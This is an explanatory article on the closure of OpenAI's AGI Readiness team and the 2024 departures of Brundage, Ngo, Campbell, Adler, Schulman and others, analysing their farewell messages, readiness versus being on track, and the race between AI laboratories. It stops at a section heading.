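# The end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and the senior departures of late 2024

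## OpenAI in 2024, the AGI Readiness team, and who left

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with eleven founders, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Between August and November 2024, co-founder John Schulman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and head of safety research Lilian Weng left the company. In October, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on whether the company and the rest of the world could handle AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned as it closed, and three of his colleagues had left by the end of the year.

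OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article on Brundage's resignation, quotes this definition alongside his own account of readiness. A system would meet it by doing most paid work better than people do, whether or not it thinks as they do. Reporters often use a looser definition. A CNBC story on the team's closure, published by NBC DFW as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, described AGI as technology that equals or surpasses human intellect on a wide range of tasks, and added that some leaders in the field think it is close while others think it is impossible.

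In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called AGI an overloaded phrase because it suggests that a system either is or isn't AGI. His team had been working on a scale of levels instead. He used "ready for AGI" to mean, roughly, able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. Readiness in this sense is a matter of degree, and one can assess a company's readiness long before any system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI.

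Alignment is the narrower, mostly technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A laboratory could solve it and still be unready for AGI, for instance because someone could steal the model, or because nobody had decided who may use it and for what. OpenAI had separate teams for alignment and AGI readiness, and it closed both in 2024.

### A nonprofit board over a company

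In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its directors have a duty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the role of such a board in 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he told the jury that the board oversees the people who run the organization, and that one of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Brundage had worried about the for-profit arm when it was new, because OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what had drawn him there. According to comments of his that Obsolete reprinted, he came to accept it after looking into the steps the company had taken to keep the organization centered on its mission.

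In early October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and it had a $4 billion credit line on top. It needed the money because it expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to NBC DFW. Obsolete cited reports that OpenAI was trying to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns) as a condition of keeping the $6.6 billion. So when the AGI Readiness team closed later in October, it was unsettled who would control the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

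OpenAI grew from about 180 employees at the end of 2020 to about 770 in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. More than half of the staff when Brundage left had therefore been there for less than a year.

### The firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit board used its main power for the only time and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board alleged that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Murati briefly stood in as chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he was resigning, and more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. Brundage was among the first to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman but then changed his mind.

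Altman returned within days, under pressure from investors as well as staff. According to *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), people with technology and business backgrounds then replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had removed him. Sutskever lost his board seat but stayed at the company for a while, and Brockman came back as president. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes. The episode gave staff who worked on safety reason to question how much authority the nonprofit had, since its board had removed Altman and failed to keep him out.

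### The end of the Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Both resigned in May 2024, about ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

When Leike left, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," in a post that Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Outsiders could check his complaint about resources against a public promise, which matters for how much weight to give his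 remark. Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more work to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

In July, OpenAI also moved Aleksander Madry from head of Preparedness, the team that measured catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. Other changes pointed toward more oversight. In May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which reviewed the company's safeguards over 90 days, and in September it announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board.

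### What the AGI Readiness team did

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its Policy team. He had earned a doctorate at Arizona State University, held a research post at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He later became Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. Under him, Policy Research started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for harmful behavior, and led work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results.

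In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Steven Adler, who worked under Brundage, described how what he calls the governance team became the AGI Readiness team. By his account, the governance team had drawn policymakers' attention to several subjects, including regulation of the most capable models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and compute governance, which uses computing hardware as a lever for AI policy. The team then looked for policy questions further out and settled on what it would take, if OpenAI or anyone else built AGI, to govern it safely, spread its benefits to everyone and avoid destabilizing shocks. Neither Adler nor Brundage dates the change. But the paper on frontier regulation that Adler lists among the governance team's work came out in July 2023, so the AGI Readiness team was at most a little over a year old when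 OpenAI closed it.

Brundage divided the team's remit into OpenAI's own readiness to look after increasingly powerful systems and the world's readiness to manage them, which included regulating OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, another member, testified in 2026 that the team worried particularly about concentrations of power, with a few companies holding a disproportionate share of AI capability. Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board, so the published research is an incomplete guide to the advice most relevant to the company's own readiness.

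Neither OpenAI nor Brundage said how large the team was. Brundage mentions only the "dozens of people" he managed over six years. The team's best-known members besides him were Adler; Campbell, who had led a group called Policy Frontiers; and Richard Ngo, a governance researcher. Pamela Mishkin led a sub-team on Economic Research, which had separated from AGI Readiness shortly before AGI Readiness ended.

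The team's tests for dangerous capabilities have probably had the most influence of all its work. Adler and Campbell led them while the group was still the governance team. These tests assess whether a model could do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. In one common design, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The difference is the "uplift" that the model provides. The results can depend on the choice of statistical test, and Adler noted that critics of OpenAI's studies had found a significant effect by choosing a different one. He considered the tests for dangerous capabilities a big improvement on what came before but thought they did not go far enough. He saw no good answers in place for what a company should do after they show that a model has become dangerous.

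Campbell and Adler also worked on how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents are a problem for websites, which have long used puzzles and photographs to tell people from programs. AI systems can now solve the puzzles and are getting better at faking the photographs. Adler's main project in this period was a proposed remedy, the personhood credential, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

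For example, a passport with a smart chip already carries a government signature certifying that it is genuine. A separate issuer could check that signature with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and then give the holder a credential that means only "this is a US passport holder". A website would accept the credential without learning the holder's name. Adler compared the present internet to the web before HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site rather than an impostor.

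Adler acknowledged that the scheme has drawbacks. If people can recover lost credentials, somebody must keep a record linking each credential to its owner, which weakens privacy. If people can choose among several issuers, a person who collects five credentials can run five fake accounts. Adler accepted the second drawback because he did not want everyone to depend on one provider. The largest existing system, World (formerly Worldcoin), uses a biometric scan and comes with a cryptocurrency. Altman is one of its backers.

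On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was resigning and that the team was ending. He worked until that Friday. Economic Research moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members went to various teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI did not lay the members off. Campbell testified that they had the chance to find other jobs in the company, but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

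### Who left, and when

The nine people who left that autumn had quite different jobs. Schulman worked on alignment and had been instrumental in launching ChatGPT. Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who all announced their exits on the same day in September, ran technology and research. Weng led Safety Systems, the larger group that builds safeguards for released models. Only Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler came from the policy and governance side, so the departures can't all be read as judgments on the AGI Readiness team.

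| Announced | Who | Time at OpenAI | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | Almost nine years | Anthropic |
| 25 September 2024 | Mira Murati, chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, research chief; Barret Zoph, research vice president | Murati: six and a half years | Murati: founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| 23 October 2024 | Miles Brundage, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | Over six years | Independent policy work; later founded AVERI, an institute for AI verification and evaluation |
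| 8 November 2024 | Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety | Since 2018 | Thinking Machines Lab; back at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| 13 November 2024 | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | Since 2021 | Independent research |
| About 30 November 2024 | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | Almost three and a half years | A break, with no new employer named |
| 27 January 2025 (left late 2024) | Steven Adler, safety researcher | Four years | Independent writing on AI policy |

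Schulman's exit left three of the eleven founders at the company, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. One of them, Brockman, was starting a sabbatical that he said would last until the end of the year. Weng's last day was 15 November, according to *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she later stepped down from Murati's company because of stress and illness and returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

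Ngo resigned three weeks after Brundage, and Data Center Dynamics described him as following Brundage out of the company. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* covered Ngo's resignation the day it happened. Adler announced his departure on a Monday in late January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported only that he had left "late last year", so he may have left before or after Campbell.

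Some reporting on Campbell's 2026 testimony got her history at OpenAI wrong. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) said she joined the "AGI readiness team in 2021", but no such team existed then. She joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, the service through which outside developers build on OpenAI's models, and later moved to Policy Research. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment were to close, but OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May, and Brundage had announced the end of AGI Readiness in October. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quoted her farewell message, which lists the dissolution of AGI Readiness and Brundage's departure among her reasons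 for leaving.

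## What the AGI Readiness staff said when they left

Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler each published a farewell. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell sent theirs to colleagues first, so those messages include advice to people who were staying. Adler wrote his for the public and posted it on X about ten weeks after his last day. Alongside his message, Brundage also published a Substack post of several thousand words, the fullest account any of the four gave at the time.

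### Why Brundage left

Brundage wrote the post as answers to questions he expected people to ask. He had followed OpenAI since its founders announced it in 2015, and he called advising its executives and board on AGI readiness essentially his dream job. He gave three reasons for leaving and said they were hard to rank.

One reason was that his job left him no time for some subjects he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on publication had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that people inside a company find it hard to judge it impartially, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he felt that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could do more for the world's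 readiness from outside.

Brundage did not name any of OpenAI's gaps. An X user quoted by Obsolete inferred from his remark about having told the executives that he had probably seen they weren't listening, since he would surely have new things to say on the subject in future. That is a reasonable guess, but judging from his post, he may equally have decided that the executives had heard his case and another audience needed it more.

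Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that Brundage may have left because his role had shrunk, a motive Brundage did not mention. His job had once covered safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but by 2024 it covered only how to handle a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired senior people with backgrounds in government and politics, such as Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, who took over some of the nearer-term policy work. Chatterji then took over the economists. Silicon Valley calls it "getting layered" when a growing company puts new senior staff above or around an early employee, whose role shrinks. Meyer thought the loss of the economics group might have been the final straw. The narrowing of the job is documented, but the motive is Meyer's inference, and Brundage did not respond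 to his request for comment before publication.

The post is friendly toward OpenAI. Brundage wrote that he was excited to see the company continue to increase its investment in safety culture and processes, and he advised most people who could work there to do so. Obsolete acknowledged that he might simply have had few complaints, but suggested another explanation for the tone. Public criticism by a departing safety researcher puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. Losing those recruits matters little if the company's leaders will never change their minds, but it could matter a great deal if they are persuadable and AGI may be only years away. A critic who still had some hope for OpenAI would therefore have a reason to write gently. But a contented employee would have written much the same post, so the tone is weak evidence in either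 direction.

### "Not ready" and "on track"

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. His definition of readiness refers to "increasingly capable" AI, so the standard rises as models improve. A company could handle this year's models well and still be unready for those it expects to build in three years.

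Brundage then wrote, "I don't think this is a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership." He distinguished this from the question of whether OpenAI and the world were "on track to be ready" by the time it mattered. He added that the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a town expects a flood in ten years and needs a wall six meters high to survive it. The wall is now two meters high, so the town is not ready. If the builders add half a meter a year, the wall will be seven meters high when the flood comes, and the town is on track. If they add a quarter of a meter a year, it will be four and a half meters high, and the town is in serious trouble. The town is not ready today in either case, so a resident who knows only that cannot tell whether they need to move away.

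The town's readiness depends on the forecast as much as on the building. If the builders keep adding half a meter a year, but new measurements show that the flood will come in six years, the wall will be only five meters high when it arrives. The town will have gone from on track to off track even though the builders haven't slowed down.

Brundage listed several things that would decide whether OpenAI and the world were on track, including how safety and security culture develops, how regulation affects companies' incentives, and how the facts about AI capabilities and the difficulty of safety turn out. In the example, culture and regulation correspond to the speed of the builders, the pace of AI progress to the date of the flood, and the difficulty of safety to the height the wall must reach. In 2024 nobody knew the date or the height, so the question is much harder to answer for AGI than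 for a town with a good hydrologist who can estimate both.

Brundage left the question open. He sounded optimistic when he called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction. He sounded less hopeful when he said he expected to work on the remaining gaps for the rest of his career. But he meant the world's gaps as well as OpenAI's, and a problem can take that long even if work on it is going fairly well.

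Most of the news coverage missed this distinction. The CNBC story that NBC DFW published quoted the sentence about nobody being ready but left out the one that followed. Meyer quoted the remark about OpenAI's leadership but cut the sentence off before the part about being on track. Obsolete printed the whole passage and called the second sentence a "less than reassuring clarification", but its subheading gave only Brundage's view that the world is not ready for powerful AI.

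The omission changed the meaning. A reader who sees only the first sentence will probably understand that an insider had quit and warned that his company was failing. Read with the second, the first is close to a truism, since nobody in October 2024 had built AGI or finished preparing for it. The shortened version also left out something worrying, the clause about a lifetime's work, which was the closest Brundage came to giving an opinion on whether preparation was going fast enough.

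Brundage was probably right that OpenAI's leaders would not have disputed the first sentence. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, another senior executive, for their input on earlier drafts, though he wrote that the views were his own. The company did not contradict him when reporters asked about his departure. But the agreement means less than it may seem to, because a chief executive loses nothing by accepting that his company is unready for a technology that does not exist yet. Admitting that it would still be unready when the technology arrived would be much more serious, and Brundage did not claim that anyone at OpenAI had done so.

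Brundage described the world's unreadiness in detail that outsiders can check or dispute, but he published nothing comparable about OpenAI's. He wrote that the office overseeing exports of advanced chips was short of staff and money, and that there was little serious discussion of the ultimate purpose of export policy. He thought that AI could, within years, bring enough growth for people to retire early at a high standard of living, and that society was politically and culturally unprepared for this. He worried that, before then, some people who desperately wanted work wouldn't find it. He also expected a growing gap between free and paid AI, and feared that the world might be "sleepwalking" into a division between cognitive haves and have-nots.

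### What Brundage asked of his colleagues

Obsolete reprinted Brundage's message to staff, which is much shorter than the post and more candid about the company's habits. He told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who would sustain "a culture of rigorous decision-making about development and deployment", and he singled out internal deployment, which he expected to become more important over time.

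Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. Most of the safeguards that outsiders can see, such as system cards, come with a public launch. A company that uses a powerful model on its own code or research takes some of the same risks without a launch to prompt those checks. Brundage added that OpenAI had limited time to improve its culture and processes before it had to look after much more powerful systems, which suggested to colleagues that he did not think they were good enough yet.

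Brundage wrote that some colleagues had told him they were sad to see him go and had appreciated his willingness to raise concerns. He noticed an underlying assumption that raising concerns is risky and that only certain people are in a position to do it. He thought people almost always overestimate the risk. OpenAI would not make the right decisions if its staff gave in to groupthink, he wrote, so they had an obligation to speak their minds, with kindness, even when it was hard. His account is slight evidence that some of his colleagues thought dissent was risky. Brundage believed they were mistaken, but he had been at the company for six years and had access to the board, and a new employee might have faced a greater risk.

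In the post he explained that the staff's attitudes mattered so much because regulation settles few of the decisions frontier AI companies make, leaving most to the people who work there. He thought every product launch on the way to more capable AI influenced norms and regulation, and that early choices could be hard to reverse. He therefore wanted safety-minded people to work at OpenAI, including on its products, and to use their influence there.

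### What he asked of governments

Brundage did not expect good culture to be enough. He wrote that companies and governments will not necessarily give safety and security the attention they deserve by default, and said he did not mean OpenAI in particular. He argued that a company that releases an unsafe system bears only part of the harm, so it will tend to spend less on safety than society would want. He also argued that companies cannot easily prove to one another how careful they are being, so each assumes that its rivals are cutting corners, or will later, and feels pressure to do the same.

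Brundage saw the corner-cutting in everyday problems, such as biased or invented answers, as well as in preparation for catastrophes. He granted that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, since a company will lose customers if its chatbot embarrasses them. But he thought it irresponsible to rely on these incentives for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across many people, or unlikely but enormous, because the market punishes a company for such risks too late or not at all.

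He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most. That left little time to build new institutions, so he favored using existing legal powers and shaping how the European Union carried out its AI Act, which had already passed. He also asked Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute, to give the government more capacity to think clearly about AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, so that it could find out where advanced chips go after they leave the country. He wanted research into how a company could show that its systems are safe without giving away its secrets, a problem he compared to verification in arms control.

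OpenAI's position on regulation was less clear. Obsolete noted that the company had long spoken in favor of AI rules, but it had formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have been the first major binding AI safety law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, less than four weeks before Brundage announced that he was leaving. Brundage did not mention the bill in his post.

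He disagreed more openly with his employer on China. Obsolete counted Altman among the prominent supporters of the idea that democratic countries should race autocratic ones to build advanced AI. Brundage argued that a zero-sum attitude makes bad outcomes more likely, including corner-cutting on safety and a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He thought Western countries would very likely stay well ahead, but that autocratic countries had enough computing hardware and algorithmic progress to build very sophisticated systems anyway, so a lead would not remove the need to cooperate. He wanted Western countries to develop AI without others seeing it as a threat to their safety or to the survival of their governments. He knew many would call this naive, and replied that countries had often managed catastrophic risks through cooperation.

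If Brundage was right, a government that tried to prepare for AGI by racing to build it would make it arrive sooner and make everyone less careful along the way. A supporter of the race would answer that restraint helps only if the other side also shows it. Brundage accepted that the existing proposals for international cooperation were poor, and he cited a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European physics laboratory, as an idea too vague to judge.

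### OpenAI's reply

In a statement carried by NBC DFW, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do his policy research outside industry and was deeply grateful for his contributions. The company expected him to have an impact "on a wider scale" and to keep raising the quality of policymaking in industry and government. Brundage acknowledged in his post that OpenAI had also offered to support his new work.

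The spokesperson discussed only Brundage's career. They did not respond to his claim that OpenAI was unready for AGI, or explain why the company had ended the team or who would now advise the board on the subject. A statement about a departing employee is not an obvious place for any of that, but OpenAI could easily have used it to say that Brundage had misjudged its readiness, if it thought so.

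### Ngo's two halves of the mission

Ngo had worked under Brundage for three years, and he wrote that the period after Brundage's exit felt like a natural time to leave too. He posted his message on Slack and then on X, where he asked people to read it more literally than most departure messages because he had tried to include only things he straightforwardly believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, replied that he hoped Ngo would someday be free to say everything he believed. The exchange suggests that readers can trust each sentence of the message but should not assume it covers everything.

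Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, Data Center Dynamics reported. He had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", which had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. He did not say which events he meant. He was writing in mid-November 2024, almost exactly a year after the board fired Altman, so they could include that dispute and its aftermath, the end of the Superalignment team, the plans to restructure the company and the closure of his own team.

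Ngo lost trust in OpenAI, but his message contains no complaint about any particular safety practice. He could have thought the company's safety research excellent and still have doubted that its leaders would use the results well.

Ngo then called OpenAI "insanely ambitious" for having set out to make AGI go well. He thought the "making AGI" part of that mission was well on track. But over time, he and others had come to see that making a "robustly positive" contribution to the "go well" part was much harder, especially on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. A contribution is robustly positive if it helps across many possible futures. Research that makes models easier to control, for example, may also make them more useful and so speed up the race to build stronger ones. Whether it does good on balance depends on guesses about the future that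 nobody can check.

His contrast partly answers the question Brundage left open. In the example of the town, Ngo was fairly confident that the flood was coming on schedule, but much less confident that he knew how to build the wall. He blamed the difficulty of the work more than any lack of effort at OpenAI. He wrote that it is hard to plan for the future, and that the scale of AGI can amplify people's biases, rationalizations and tribalism, including his own. Staff at a rival laboratory would face the same difficulty, and so would Ngo, who was about to become an independent researcher.

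Transformer described Ngo's exit as especially symbolic because he had worked on AI safety since 2018, longer than most people in the field, and had co-written a well-known paper on the alignment problem in modern AI systems. The article also noted that his letter was not entirely negative. Ngo said he had really enjoyed his time at OpenAI and was leaving partly because he felt drawn to work more publicly, with a wider range of collaborators, on AI governance and the theory of alignment. He ended by telling his colleagues that he expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped they would be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission".

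### Campbell's advice

Campbell posted her farewell on Slack and, some days later, on her Substack. Like Ngo, she connected her decision with Brundage's, writing that after his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she believed she could pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AGI more effectively from outside. Brundage had announced his resignation and the team's end together. Futurism reported that his resignation had led OpenAI to dissolve the team, but neither he nor Campbell wrote that, and the decision to dissolve the team could as easily have led to his resignation.

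She was fond of OpenAI and glad it had supported what she called a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", such as work on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). She thought this research becomes important only when people take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world. It broke her heart a little that she could not see a place for herself to continue it at the company.

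This is the most concrete thing any of the four wrote about OpenAI as a workplace. It concerns one person's prospects, and OpenAI may have meant others to carry on parts of the work. But Campbell had worked there for more than three years and had just had the chance to look for another role at the company, so her view of what was available deserves some weight.

She had also been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year", and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. Like Ngo, she did not say which shifts. She acknowledged that change is inevitable with growth and hoped the company could strengthen what had made it special to her. Futurism took its opening line from this passage and described her as the latest researcher to leave amid concerns about OpenAI's safety practices, though her own remark about those practices was more careful.

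She ended her message with advice for her colleagues. She asked them to remember that the mission is not simply to build AGI, since there was still much to do to make sure it benefits humanity. She also asked them to take seriously the prospect that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be sufficient for the vastly more powerful systems they thought could arrive this decade. Finally, she asked them to try to say true things even when these are inconvenient, and to act with gravity because what they were building was not just another tech product.

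In her request about safety, Campbell said that the current approach might fail and that her colleagues should treat that possibility as real. Her doubt matters because her work at OpenAI had included tests for dangerous capabilities, and people who work on a test usually know its weak points better than those who only read the results. Among other questions, she planned to think next about how far such tests can go as an approach to safety and where they fall short.

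The advice isn't necessarily an accusation, and a plea for honesty doesn't prove dishonesty, since people also give this kind of advice to groups they admire. But Brundage had told the same staff five weeks earlier to speak their minds and beware of groupthink, so two people who left the same team spent part of a short goodbye on candor. They had worked together closely enough that the second may have been echoing the first.

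### Adler and the race

Adler wrote on X in January 2025 that he had left in mid-November after four years, according to NewsX. His exit came within days of Ngo's and about two weeks before Campbell's. He described his time at OpenAI as a wild ride with many chapters, and listed tests for dangerous capabilities, the safety and control of agents, AGI, and online identity.

He warned about competition between laboratories and between countries, calling an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they all raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development, and that when he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that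 long.

Adler's two claims about alignment correspond to Brundage's two questions, one about present readiness and the other about being on track. The first claim was that no laboratory had a solution. If that is true, no laboratory was ready by Brundage's definition, since a company that can't make its systems pursue the right aims can't safely develop much stronger ones. The second was that racing makes a solution in time less likely. Adler went further than Brundage here, though he did not put a number on the risk or say that the race was already lost.

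Adler called the situation a "really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing its own behavior alone. For example, two laboratories might each have a new model and have to choose between spending six months on safety tests and releasing at once. A laboratory that skips the tests wins customers and investors if its rival runs them, and avoids losing its own if its rival skips them too. Both therefore skip the tests, and both end up worse off than if they had tested, because neither has gained on the other and their models are riskier. Adler argued that even a laboratory that truly wants to develop AGI responsibly faces others that can cut corners to catch up, perhaps disastrously, and that this pushes everyone to go faster.

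A rule that binds every laboratory would remove the reward for skipping the tests. Adler hoped that laboratories would be candid about the "real safety regs" needed to stop the race. Such a rule works only if each company can tell whether the others are obeying it, and Brundage's proposals for verification address that problem.

The example overstates the incentive to skip safety tests. As Brundage had pointed out, the tests also protect a company from expensive failures, so skipping them is not always profitable. The equilibrium is worst for rare and catastrophic risks, where a company can skip precautions for years before anything goes wrong.

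On the day of Adler's post, investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had apparently matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would move up some of its releases, Nolan reported in the same article. He did not say that OpenAI would shorten any safety tests to do so, but a competitor's success had changed OpenAI's schedule within days, which is the first step in the process Adler described.

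Nolan introduced Adler as an OpenAI safety researcher and did not mention the AGI Readiness team, so readers had little reason to connect Adler's post with the team's closure. Adler had criticized every laboratory, and the article quotes no reason he gave for leaving OpenAI in particular. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made a similar complaint to the Financial Times, calling the AGI race "a race towards the edge of a cliff". Russell's agreement strengthens the argument about competition, but he had never worked on OpenAI's safeguards, so it is not evidence of their condition.

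### What the four farewells were about

The claims in the farewells concern OpenAI's condition at the time, the direction it was taking, the whole industry, or the speaker's own career.

| | OpenAI's state | OpenAI's direction | The whole industry | The speaker's career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Not ready for AGI; has gaps, which he described only to executives and the board; some staff think dissent is costly | Investment in safety culture growing; new board members a good step; on track or not, an open question | No frontier lab is ready, nor is the world; companies cut corners; racing China makes this worse | Wants independence and freedom to publish; has given most of his advice |
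| Ngo | None | "Making AGI" well on track; events of the past year weakened his trust | Helping AGI go well is harder than he had thought | No single reason; wants to work more publicly |
| Campbell | Current safety approach might not suffice for far stronger systems; no place for her research | Unsettled by the past year's shifts and the loss of colleagues | None | Can serve the mission better outside |
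| Adler | None of its own | None | No lab has solved alignment; the race is a gamble that pushes everyone to speed up | Left after four years; fears for his own future |

The four said least about the state of OpenAI itself, and spoke of it only in general terms. None of them named a test that the company had skipped, a safeguard that had failed or a decision that had gone wrong. Such details reached the press that year from other sources. Meyer repeated a report from unnamed sources that staff had been given just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That same month, Leike complained publicly that his team was short of computing power. The claim of being "not ready" is one that hardly anyone would deny, and it is nearly impossible for an outsider to check, unlike the claims about testing time and computing power.

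There are slightly more claims about direction, mostly from Ngo and Campbell. Both were troubled by roughly the same twelve months, but neither said what in particular had troubled them. Because they had shared a manager and lived through the same events, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, though it does suggest that the unease was not just one person's grievance.

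The former employees made their boldest statements about the industry as a whole, where they had the least to lose, because someone who says that no laboratory has solved alignment accuses nobody in particular. Brundage and Adler also had a substantive reason to focus on the industry. Both believed that competition would push any company toward carelessness, however well its leaders behaved. If they were right, OpenAI's own plans and culture could only partly determine whether it would be ready in time.

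## What the executives and research leaders said when they left

John Schulman, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng had run most of OpenAI's research and much of its safety work. They were better placed than the AGI Readiness staff to know what the newest models could do and how carefully the company tested them. All five published short farewells in 2024, mostly expressing thanks and pride in the work, with a sentence or two about their plans. None of them used their farewell to assess OpenAI's readiness for AGI.

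### Schulman's denial

When Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, he was head of alignment science and co-led post-training, the stage at which researchers refine a trained model before it goes into ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). He also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which the company had set up in May. The Decoder reported that he had been due to take over Jan Leike's position. About two months before he left, he said on a podcast that AGI could arrive within two to three years.

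Schulman announced his resignation on X on the night of Monday 5 August. He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, and he thought Anthropic would give him new perspectives and colleagues "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" and that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" (quoted in Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic*). He called the decision personal.

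Readers had reason to suspect otherwise, because Leike had made the same move less than three months earlier after complaining publicly that his team was short of computing power. The two men's statements could still both be true. Leike described what his team had received up to May, and Schulman described the leaders' commitment, which may have grown after Leike embarrassed them. Leike's team also studied how to control systems that did not exist yet, whereas Schulman worked on post-training, which improves the models that OpenAI sells, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for it.

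As head of alignment science, Schulman knew what support the company gave, but he was also vouching for an area he had helped to run. His move to Anthropic suggests that he thought it was a better place for his own research, even if OpenAI funded that research well, perhaps because several people he wanted to work with had already left OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Murati's start-up, as Fortune (2025) reported.

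A few hours after Schulman's post, Greg Brockman announced his sabbatical. "The mission is far from complete; we still have a safe AGI to build," he wrote. He meant this as a promise to come back, but it also fits Brundage's later claim that nobody in OpenAI's leadership would dispute that the company was not ready for AGI.

### Three exits in one day

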